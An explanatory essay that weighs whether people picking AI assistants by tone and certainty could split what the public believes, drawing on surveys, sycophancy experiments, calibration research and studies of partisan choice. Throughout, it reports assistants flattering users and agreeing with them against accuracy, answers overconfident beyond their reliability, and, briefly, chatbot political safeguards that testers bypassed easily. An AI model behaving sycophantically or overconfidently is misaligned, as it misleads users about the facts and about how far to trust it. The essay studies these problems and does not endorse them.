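# How choosing AI assistants by style and certainty could fragment what people believe

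## The concern and the terms needed to assess it

An AI assistant is a conversational program that runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are among the best known. They differ in tone, in how sure they sound and in how readily they contradict the user, and companies let users set some of this. The concern is that if people pick the assistant whose manner suits them, and assistants that differ in manner also differ in content, people who ask the same question may come away with different facts. *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an article about a large 2026 survey on the technology news site The Decoder, lists reinforced beliefs and a splintered public debate as risks. It also lists the opposite hope, that chatbots will make hard subjects accessible and show people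 a wider range of perspectives.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a café owner hears that her town will raise its minimum wage slightly. She asks three AI assistants whether the increase will lead to job losses, and says she is fairly sure it will. Economists have argued over this for decades and published findings on both sides.

The warm assistant says that her worry makes complete sense, that owners notice things academics miss, and that studies have found fewer hours for low-paid workers after a minimum wage rise. The blunt assistant says she is wrong, because economists compared neighbouring areas with different minimum wages, found no loss of jobs, and settled the matter. The hedged assistant says that many studies of modest rises find small effects or none, that others find losses, particularly among teenagers, and that the effect depends a lot on how far the new minimum is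 above what local employers already pay. It then asks what she would expect to see in her own payroll if she were wrong.

Some of the differences between the answers are only in manner. If the blunt assistant stated its finding politely, the café owner would learn the same thing about wages. But the direction of the effect, the choice of studies, and the claim about how settled the question is would change what she concludes, whatever the assistant's manner.

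When an assistant calls a question "settled", it is making a claim about the evidence, though the confidence is easy to mistake for tone. A reader who believes the claim stops looking for more evidence. Whether she should believe it depends on the assistant's *calibration*, the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. If answers with "certainly" are right 95 times in 100, and answers with "probably" 70 times, she can use those words to judge how far to trust an answer. If both are right 70 times, "certainly" misleads her into trusting some answers more than others that are just as reliable.

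An assistant's choice of studies matters even when everything it says about them is true, as could be the case in the warm answer. Some experimental evidence supports this. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises work by Steve Rathje and colleagues, who had people discuss American political disputes with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. When the chatbots supplied facts, the validating one left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one. Without facts, the researchers found no such difference. In that experiment, one-sided facts seem to have caused most of the effect, and validation itself rather little of it.

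A workable test is to rewrite all three answers in the same plain prose and see whether they would still give a reader different estimates of how likely the rise is to cause job losses, which they would in this case.

### Terms

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Agreement alone is not a fault, because the user may be right. SycEval, a 2025 evaluation that Iyer also describes, distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, where the model gives in to a user's false belief, from "progressive" sycophancy, where pressure from the user leads it to the correct answer. The overall rate SycEval reports, 58% of interactions, includes both kinds, so it is not a rate of harm.

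*Personalisation* means adapting answers to a user based on settings the user chose, stored memory, or traits the system infers from the conversation. It does not have to involve sycophancy. For example, an assistant is personalising when it remembers a user's nut allergy and warns them that a recipe contains nuts. *Preference feedback* is people's ratings or comparisons of answers, which companies use to train a model toward answers people like.

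Three older terms from the study of news and social media differ in who or what narrows the views a person encounters. In *selective exposure*, people choose sources that fit what they already believe. In a *filter bubble*, an algorithm narrows what they see by selecting content for them, a concern first raised about search engines and social feeds. In an *echo chamber*, people mostly meet others who share their views and reinforce them. The café owner could experience all three at once. She returns to the warm assistant because it agreed with her last time, its memory feature stores her opinions, and everyone at the traders' association swaps answers from the same product.

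*Fragmentation* means that groups or individuals in a population increasingly hear different things about the same questions. One person with a slanted assistant does not make a population fragmented, nor do a million people whose assistants all slant the same way. Strictly, the term covers only what people hear, not whether they believe it.

### Why answers vary

An assistant writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Suppose the answer so far is "A modest rise in the minimum wage has", and the model gives "little" a probability of 0.5, "mixed" 0.3 and "harmful" 0.05. If the software picks "little", the words after it have to fit, so an early choice can determine which studies the answer cites two sentences later.

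The software usually picks each token somewhat randomly from the likely ones, so a person who asks the same question twice can get different wording and occasionally a different conclusion. To show that an assistant treats two users differently, researchers therefore have to find a larger difference than chance produces for a single user.

Apart from chance, answers differ because the probabilities depend on the model and on the text it receives. Companies train their models on different material, adjust them with different preference feedback, and write their own standing instructions, which the user usually doesn't see. A "friendly" preset typically works as another instruction, and web search adds the articles it retrieves. The user also adds text, which for the café owner includes her remark that she is fairly sure, her earlier questions, and a saved note that she runs a business. The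 assistant can slant its answer toward business owners without a rule telling it to, if agreement tends to follow a stated opinion in the text the model learned from or in the answers that raters preferred.

*Between-assistant divergence* occurs when different assistants give different answers to the same question. *Within-assistant divergence* occurs when one assistant gives different users different answers to the same question. If the café owner uses the warm assistant and her waiter uses the blunt one, any difference between the answers they get is between-assistant divergence. If both use the warm assistant, and it agrees with her that the rise will lead to job losses and with him that it won't, the divergence is within-assistant.

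Researchers can study divergence between assistants fairly easily by sending one question to every product from a fresh account. Divergence within an assistant depends on histories that only the company and the user can see, so researchers mostly have to invent users or recruit volunteers. Assistants that disagree with each other fragment owners and waiters as groups only if the two groups favour different assistants; otherwise both hear the same mixture of answers. An assistant that adapts to its users can fragment the groups even if everyone uses that same assistant.

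Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that 44% use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Because ChatGPT leads by so much, much of any fragmentation in the United States would have to happen among ChatGPT users. The shares also add up to more than twice the 49% of adults who use any chatbot, so many people must use more than one, which makes it harder for separate audiences to form around each assistant.

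### The links in the chain

The concern is a prediction about a sequence of events, and evidence for one step is often mistaken for evidence for the whole. The steps are these:

1. Assistants differ in substance. Put the same contested question to several of them and, once the tone is gone, the answers still support different conclusions.
2. Users choose by fit. People pick an assistant or a setting because it agrees with them or sounds like their side, and do so often enough to outweigh price, habit, speed and whatever their employer pays for.
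3. Answers adapt to users. The same assistant gives people with different views, or different histories, different accounts of the facts.
4. Beliefs follow. People who receive the different accounts come to hold different beliefs, and don't simply discount them, forget them or correct them from other sources.
5. The differences persist or grow. The gap outlasts the conversation, and neither competition, later training nor contact with other people closes it.

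Not all of these steps have to hold. Steps 1 and 2 form one route to fragmentation and step 3 forms another, but either route needs steps 4 and 5 to divide what people believe in any lasting way. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a commentary from the United Nations University, describes a loop that could make differences grow, in which users rate validation highly, companies train on the ratings, and the next model validates more. On its own, that loop would make every assistant more agreeable to everyone, which widens the gaps between users of the same assistant. It would make assistants diverge from one another only if their audiences already differed.

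A little arithmetic shows how quickly a weak step shrinks the total. Take two political camps and two assistants, X and Y. Let *n* be the share of each camp that puts contested questions to an assistant at all, *a* and *b* the shares of those askers in the first and second camp who use X (the rest use Y), and *d* the difference, in percentage points of confidence in some claim, between what X and Y leave a user believing. The assistants then add

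gap = *n* × (*a* − *b*) × *d*

to the average difference between the camps. With *n* at 40%, *a* at 60%, *b* at 40% and *d* at 10 points, all of them invented values, the gap is 0.8 of a point. Now let there be a single assistant that gives the first camp X's answer and the second camp Y's. The sorting term (*a* − *b*) becomes 1, and the gap is 4 points. This is a crude model. It leaves out repeated conversations and people passing on what they heard, and an average of 0.8 can conceal a few people who moved a very long way. Still, it explains why within-assistant divergence deserves as much attention as the more visible quarrel over which company's product leans left or right.

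### How many people ask

Surveys can help estimate *n*, though the answer depends heavily on what counts as news. The broadest source is the Digital News Report, for which the polling firm YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). The report's chapter on assistants, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. The institute also ran a separate survey on AI in nine countries between August and September. According to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), a Portuguese news report on that survey, 8% of the 18,921 respondents use AI for news, and the figure for the United States is 12%. For the six countries with earlier data, Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports a rise from 3% in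 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026.

Surveys disagree about whether more people in the United States are getting news from chatbots. Atske (2026), in *News Platform Fact Sheet*, describes a Pew survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026. According to *Опрос* (2026), a second-hand report of its chatbot question by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, 15% get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Only 3% do so regularly, and 65% never do. But the trade publication Press Gazette found no rise for the US or the UK in the Digital News Report. The results may differ because the Digital News Report measures use in the past week, while Pew measures use "at least sometimes".

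Even fewer people use chatbots for politics. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 US adults surveyed in October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of that 8%, 76% asked where candidates stood, 71% checked the accuracy of something they had come across elsewhere, and 40% (roughly 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to vote. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), 1% named chatbots as their main source for the results, compared with 29% who named television.

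On these numbers, assistants cannot yet be doing much to divide the public over the day's news. But the café owner's question is a request for information, which probably would not count as news in any of these surveys, and using AI for information is several times more common. Simon reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% two years before. Among those who used it for factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. More people, 57%, had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine that week, but they did not choose the style of those answers, so the step about choosing by fit hardly applies to them.

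People who use assistants for news are more likely than the general public to be young or strongly partisan. The Reuters Institute chapter reports weekly use of 16% among people who describe themselves as very left-wing and 15% among the very right-wing, compared with 10% overall, and attributes the difference to greater interest in news at both ends of the political spectrum. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. The most common use is asking a follow-up question (42% of users), and a third of users ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about checking, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so fewer than half of users regularly check it. An average across the whole public will therefore understate what could happen among young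 and strongly partisan news followers, who rely on assistants partly to decide which other sources to believe.

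## Which assistants people choose

The most direct way users with different views could end up with different assistants is by each choosing the one that suits them. In experiments, people do this to a moderate degree. Outside experiments, habits, subscriptions and employers also affect which assistant people use, and there is less evidence that people sort themselves by opinion.

### What users can choose

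Since 2023, ChatGPT users have been able to write custom instructions, such as "be brief and don't flatter me", that the software adds to every conversation. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added preset personalities, including a friendly, a candid and a cynical one, and then separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Other companies had tried such menus earlier. Microsoft's Bing chat, for example, let users choose among three styles (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*).

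A preset mainly changes an answer's style. With custom instructions, a user can also change the content, for example by asking for a free-market view of every economic question. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots, most of which had safeguards against taking political sides. The testers found the safeguards easy to bypass, except in Gemini and in Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. A user who wants a partisan assistant could therefore often make one from a mainstream product.

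Other products have a political identity. Two of the seven chatbots in the Brookings test were overtly political, and the testers noted that new ones had appeared on conservative social media sites and performed unevenly. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, has an assistant called Arya. The Washington Post tested it alongside the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*.

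Guidance from the Trump administration encourages developers to keep models ideologically neutral by default, but accepts a slant that the user has prompted or can readily find out about. The political scientist Andrew Hall discusses this exception in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* and proposes that companies openly offer a choice of viewpoints. In his prototype, the user reads a neutral answer first and can then ask for another from an explicitly ideological persona. All the personas run on one model, Google's Gemini, and differ only in the instructions Hall gave it, so creating a "conservative assistant" can take as little as a paragraph of instructions. Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that such a choice lowers the stakes, because no company then dictates values to everyone. He also asked whether it is good if the AI you choose "only tells you things you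 already believe".

People also prefer different styles of assistant when the subject isn't political. In *AI-Enhanced Conversational Agents for Personalized Asthma Support in People With Asthma*, a survey of patients, most respondents wanted a chatbot that was reassuring, friendly and like talking to a nurse. A sizeable minority preferred one that was direct or more like a doctor. Patients who choose different styles could still receive the same medical facts.

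### Whether users notice a slant

Someone who switches to another assistant may well get a different kind of answer on politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six assistants by having them write about parties and issues ahead of Sweden's 2026 election. When the request was neutral, GPT usually produced balanced or ambivalent text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often produced text that only supported the proposition they were writing about. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions overall, and Grok differed from the others on several propositions about migration, crime and gender. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports that De Bie and colleagues found a strong preference for progressive values and environmentalism in Gemini and a tendency toward conservative nationalism in Grok.

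Users can sort themselves only by differences they perceive, or think they perceive. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans on how 24 models answered questions about 30 political topics, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) explains that respondents compared anonymised answers head to head and judged their partisan slant, so a product's reputation could not affect the result.

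Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. A lean that nearly all assistants share gives nobody a reason to prefer one to another. It might discourage Republicans from using assistants at all, or lead some of them to a product that promises something else, but the audiences of the mainstream products will separate only if users see differences among those products.

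Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, respondents perceived them as more neutral, and Republicans reported modestly more interest in using the models in future. That suggests some demand for a better political fit, though people can say they are interested without acting on it.

According to Hall, the same research found that Democrats preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but that both liked neutral answers most. If people acted on that preference, companies competing for users would have a reason to move toward the middle. Hall doubts that people always would, because he thinks they may want neutrality on reflection and still enjoy agreement in the moment. The topics also tended to involve trade-offs between values, where a reader can dislike an answer without thinking it factually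 wrong. People might judge answers differently on a factual question like the café owner's, about how a higher minimum wage affects employment.

### What people pick in experiments

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of an experiment that tests the sorting step directly. Michael Heseltine and colleagues had 1,884 Americans evaluate answers from four AI systems and later choose one for a task in which accurate answers earned them money. The researchers randomly varied whether the systems had recognisable brand names or neutral labels, with half the design using each, and whether participants started with political questions or general knowledge.

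Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. Participants also tended to return to a model they had preferred before: 71% did so, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random among four.

If there were only two assistants, one congenial to each party, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% of each party picks its congenial assistant and 40% picks the other. The earlier invented example of two camps had the same split.

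The gap does not show how much people care about political fit, because that also depends on how different the assistants seemed to them. Törnberg and colleagues express the relation, again for two assistants, as

*g* = tanh(*α* × *d*)

Here *g* is the gap between the parties (0.199 in the paid task), *α* is how strongly users respond to fit, and *d* is half the difference between the two assistants' distances from the user's own position, on a scale from −1 for the far left to 1 for the far right. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to its input at first, then levels off at 1. A gap of 0.199 fits an *α* of 2.02 if *d* is 0.10, or an *α* of 4.03 if *d* is 0.05. If the assistants later moved apart until *d* was 0.20, the formula would predict a gap of 0.38 with the first *α* and 0.67 with the second.

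It is also unclear how much people based their choices on the answers. The values in Törnberg and colleagues' model imply that about 65% of participants returned to a previously preferred system when it had a neutral label, and about 77% did when it had its brand name. Names therefore seem to strengthen loyalty, and they may also explain part of the gap between the parties. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that the American raters, without seeing Grok's name, judged it the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. If Republicans nonetheless favour Grok, some of them are probably choosing it for its reputation or its owner, Elon Musk.

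The comparison is loose because xAI, the company that makes Grok, has released several versions of it, and De Bie and colleagues found that Grok leaned the other way. Still, a Republican who chooses Grok for its name may not get more conservative answers.

Eder and colleagues removed the influence of reputation by using a single model, a version of GPT-5, and examined which kinds of similarity matter to users. They had 1,000 people in the UK each discuss one of five topics with it for three to five minutes, such as higher taxes for the rich or whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment. The researchers randomly assigned hidden instructions that made the model outgoing or reserved and had it argue for or against the proposition. Participants then rated the assistant they had talked to. These ratings indicate how much people liked the assistant they were given, so they are weaker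 evidence than Heseltine's about which assistants people choose.

Participants found the model more trustworthy, more competent, warmer and more satisfying when it shared their opinion. Standardised coefficients ranged from 0.16 for satisfaction to 0.22 for trust, so a participant one standard deviation closer to the model's opinion trusted it about a fifth of a standard deviation more. Shared opinion accounted for less than 5% of the variation in trust, though the preference was consistent and Eder and colleagues call it strong.

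Matching personalities brought no such benefit, and the coefficients were slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.07. Outgoing and reserved participants rated the outgoing model about equally, but reserved participants rated the reserved model lower than outgoing participants did.

These results support only part of *similarity-attraction theory*, the idea from social psychology that people are drawn to others who share their attitudes, values and personality, possibly because similar people understand and validate each other. Earlier research by Nass and Lee had suggested that users also prefer computers with personalities like their own. Reserved people did not show this preference here. Eder and colleagues suggest that they may find it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner, or that users may have become accustomed to outgoing assistants. If people had chosen assistants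 with personalities like their own, audiences would have divided by temperament, which, unlike opinion, has no obvious connection to what people believe about subjects such as taxes.

People can favour an assistant that shares their opinions without liking flattery. Someone who believes that space exploration pays for itself will think an assistant that agrees is right, and it is sensible to trust a source that gets things right. Researchers at Bocconi University, Stanford and Sciences Po registered a trial for May 2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, that could separate this trust from a liking for agreement itself. Participants rate AI answers with stars, and the researchers vary when they reveal the correct answers. If someone who already knows that an answer is wrong still rates it highly for agreeing with them, they like agreement for its own sake.

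Eder's participants liked the model that agreed with them best and thought it more persuasive, but their opinions moved more after a conversation with the model that disagreed. Some of that movement may be a statistical artefact. People who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the second time, and in this design a milder answer counts as movement toward the disagreeing model's position. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a conversation, which would have shown how large the artefact was.

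Rathje and colleagues, whose experiments on one-sided facts came up earlier, did let people choose. According to the abstract of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, the 3,285 participants in three experiments consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged their beliefs, and chose to interact with the agreeable ones. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments on personal conflicts in which Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference.

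However, a chatbot instructed to challenge the user is unusual and easy to beat, so the relevant comparison is with an ordinary assistant. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* reports that Rathje and colleagues included a chatbot without special instructions in their first two experiments but not in the third.

People seem to find agreement less attractive when they can compare it with balance. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's view and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot less by a margin too large to be chance, even though they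 praised its reasoning and logical arguments. Similarly, respondents in a Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) survey cited in *Designed to Agree* said they wanted more challenge and correction from AI.

These results, and the finding that Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers most, suggest that people avoid assistants that argue against them but don't insist on ones that take their side. If so, a company with a balanced assistant has little to fear from a partisan competitor, as long as its users see the assistant as balanced. Republicans would be hard to convince of that, given how they and many Democrats rated 2025 models.

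### Choices outside the laboratory

On the social network X, users can ask whether a post is true by tagging an AI account in a reply. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered all 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search engine, between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

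This is good evidence of sorting because both bots were available in the same place and took the same effort to use. It is weaker because Grok belongs to the company that runs X, and some users will have chosen it only because it was the site's own bot. Users also tag bots in public, so someone in an argument may choose whichever fact-checker seems likely to embarrass the other side, and ask a different one in private when they want to know the answer.

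Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false. A Republican who asked only Grok and a Democrat who asked only Perplexity would have received opposite verdicts on about one in seven of these posts. Posts that prompted requests to both bots are probably more disputed than most, so opposite verdicts should be less common on ordinary claims. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, while Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Some of the bots' disagreement therefore comes from claims that are hard to rate.

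Renault and colleagues also showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in a survey experiment. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's, but not to Perplexity's. This fits the suspicion that Grok's name accounts for some of the effect in Heseltine's experiment. It also means that brand affects both which assistant people ask and whether they believe its answer.

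Democrats and Republicans can differ in their use of AI for reasons unrelated to politics. *The Politics of AI*, which draws on Gallup's panel of American workers, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in the first quarter of 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education, and when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, estimated use was higher among Republicans. These figures don't cover which assistant people use, but a difference there could also look political when it came from people's jobs if, say, law firms and universities bought licences for one assistant and oil companies for another.

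The protests over GPT-4o show that users can become attached to an assistant's manner for reasons unrelated to politics. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Four months earlier, as Hall's essay recounts, the company had rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable. Some users evidently liked the model's manner enough to pay for it and campaign publicly for its return. We can't tell from the protests how common such users are, since people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post about it.

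### Price, quality, habit and defaults

The main objection to the sorting step is that people do not usually choose an assistant for its opinions, and often do not deliberately choose one at all. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and its office software, Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google puts Gemini on Android phones. People who use an assistant because it was already on their phone are likely to be politically mixed.

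Market shares also limit how much sorting there can be. In the US, 8% of adults use Grok. If two thirds of them were Republicans, and all adults were split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, then 10.7% of Republicans and 5.3% of Democrats would use Grok, a gap of about 5 points. Even among the half of adults who use some chatbot, the gap would be around 11 points, compared with 19.9 points between the parties in Heseltine's paid task. Market shares could change quickly, but a Republican who uses an assistant now is far more likely to use ChatGPT than Grok.

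Heseltine's experiment removed most of the obstacles that produce this result, since participants had four systems in front of them and nothing to install or pay for. It therefore measures what people would do if switching were effortless, and probably overstates how much they switch now.

Quality is harder to dismiss as a motive, and the payments for accuracy were a way of testing it. The parties still chose differently when money depended on accuracy, which counts against the idea that partisans pick a congenial assistant only when nothing is at stake. But a Republican who thinks Grok is the most accurate system has no reason to drop it when accuracy pays, so the payment would restrain partisan choice only if participants believed that the congenial assistant was worse. And if the systems were about equally accurate, choosing by party cost participants no money. On X, at least, Grok and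 Perplexity matched human fact-checkers about equally often. The larger gap between the parties in the paid task does not show that money increased partisanship, because that task also came later, after participants had had more time to form a view of each system.

Habit's overall effect on sorting is unclear. It keeps people from leaving an assistant whose answers they dislike, which slows the separation of audiences. But if politics influenced their first choice, habit preserves that choice long after they have stopped comparing assistants. Saved memories and old conversations strengthen the effect, because users lose them when they switch. Törnberg and colleagues caution that the 71% who returned to an earlier choice may have done so because they still preferred the same answers or trusted the same brand, rather than out of habit.

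Republicans who use Grok because X put it in front of them now get the same answers as Republicans who sought it out, but the two groups would react differently if its politics shifted. Users who arrived by default are unlikely to notice or care, so a shift will neither drive them away nor attract others like them. Users who choose an assistant because it fits their views will come or go in response, so audiences will separate further as the assistants' politics diverge.

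Price and defaults mainly discourage people from switching products. They hardly affect someone who stays with ChatGPT and writes a custom instruction, which takes a minute. People who don't write one are put off by the effort or have never thought of it. Hall is unsure how often people would accept even a second viewpoint offered during a conversation, although that would be the easiest of his designs to use. If few people change their settings, those choices will divide users less than any adjustments the assistant makes without asking.

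## How tone and certainty change what users trust and what they are told

People can be drawn to an assistant that shares their opinions, but they also tend to trust advisers who sound sure. How sure an answer sounds affects how firmly users believe it, and users who never open the settings still get the assistant's default manner. Training a model to sound warmer can also make it wrong more often.

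### Why people trust advisers who sound sure

The *confidence heuristic*, a term from the psychologists Price and Stone, is the habit of treating an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Wake Forest University (2001) describes experiments in which students compared two financial advisers, one of whom expressed more confidence that a given stock would rise. Two thirds said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

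Trusting advisers who sound certain is often sensible, because people who know a subject well can usually be more definite about it. It fails when advisers sound certain for some other reason. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) give two such reasons. Advisers, like most people, overestimate their own accuracy, and some may also exaggerate their certainty on purpose because they believe it benefits them.

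Whether sounding confident makes customers trust an adviser more depends on whether they find out if the adviser was right. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had participants, mostly students, estimate people's weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the researchers varied accuracy separately. In the first experiment, participants learned the true weight after each of the early photographs. On average, they rated the credibility of a confident but inaccurate adviser at 2.23, compared with 2.84 for an unsure adviser who was equally inaccurate and 4.00 for a confident, accurate one.

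In a second experiment, participants who never learned the true weights rated accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate. On average, they moved their estimates 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way toward an unsure one's.

Other participants could pay to find out whether their adviser had been right. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Confidence also made people more likely to follow the advice.

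That last set-up is the closest to using an AI assistant, since users can check most answers but checking takes time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that with language models too, participants adjusted to an assistant's reliability only when they got feedback. The café owner may never get it, because even if she watches local employment for a year after the minimum wage goes up, she won't see what would have happened without the rise.

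### What happens when advisers compete

If customers favour confidence, advisers who compete for them have a reason to show more of it. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments that tested this by having some participants sell advice to others. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a repost of a 2009 New Scientist article, describes a similar game that Moore ran. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had picked.

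The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. When each buyer had only one adviser and decided whether to buy, advisers' answers no longer became more precise over time.

Radzevick and Moore report that advisers were overconfident with or without rivals, but more so when they had rivals. Overconfidence helped them sell in both cases. In a third experiment, competition still increased overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

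A buyer with one adviser only has to decide whether the advice is better than their own guess, and an honest "60% sure" may be enough for that. With four advisers to choose from, the buyer may pass over the honest one for someone who claims 80%, and pass over that adviser for someone who claims 95%.

Much of this carries over to AI assistants. Several companies offer answers to the same questions, users often can't judge the answers, and sounding sure takes no extra effort. The pressure to sound sure could even be stronger for assistants, because the buyers in Moore's game had some idea who had been wrong.

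The advisers in the game could change their confidence every round to attract the next buyer, but an AI company sets its model's manner mainly through training, for millions of conversations at once. Its users see no confidence score before they choose, and many stay with an assistant because of habit, price or defaults. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, can test products before they buy, and may lose more from a confident error than from a hedged answer. The experiments are good evidence that the pressure exists, but not of how strong it is in this market.

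A company may also be able to admit uncertainty without losing customers. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports on other experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, in which people rated confident advisers above those who lacked confidence, but generally rated uncertain advice, such as a probability or a range, at least as highly as certain advice. So an assistant might keep users' trust by stating firmly that the evidence on minimum wages is mixed.

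### Two assistants that are right equally often

A poorly calibrated assistant can mislead users about how often it is wrong. Suppose two assistants each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, but one always sounds 95% sure and the other always sounds 70% sure. A user who trusts how sure the first one sounds will expect 5 wrong answers in every 100 and get 30, while a user who does the same with the second will correctly expect 30.

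The first user may well be worse off than someone with no assistant. A standard way to score beliefs, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), and averages it over many questions. Lower is better. The scores are

first user: 0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.27

second user: 0.7 × (1 − 0.70)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.70)² = 0.21

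Someone who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the first user.

Overconfidence can also lead people to skip checks that would save them money. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs $100, and a $10 check always catches the error. The first user expects to lose only $5 per answer without checking, so she doesn't check, and she loses $30 on average. The second user expects to lose $30, so she pays for the check.

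If both assistants tell their users that a higher minimum wage won't cost jobs, but one sounds more certain, its user ends up 95% sure of the claim and the other assistant's user ends up 70% sure.

Good calibration alone doesn't show a user which answers to doubt. An assistant that says it is 70% sure of every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. A more useful assistant could say it is 90% sure of half its answers and 50% sure of the rest, and be right that often. It would still get 70% right overall, but a user who adopted its stated confidence would have a Brier score of 0.17 instead of 0.21 (lower is better) and would know which answers are most worth checking.

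### What users infer from an answer

Users judge for themselves how much to trust an assistant's answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 Americans read a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

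Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. On the same measure, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore left out some of the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

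The overestimate may be a different size in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so accuracy was 50% to 63%. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also now old.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and whether the wording described the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Participants trusted answers more when they sounded surer and when the explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. So an assistant may seem more reliable to a user who has asked for detailed answers, even if it is no more accurate.

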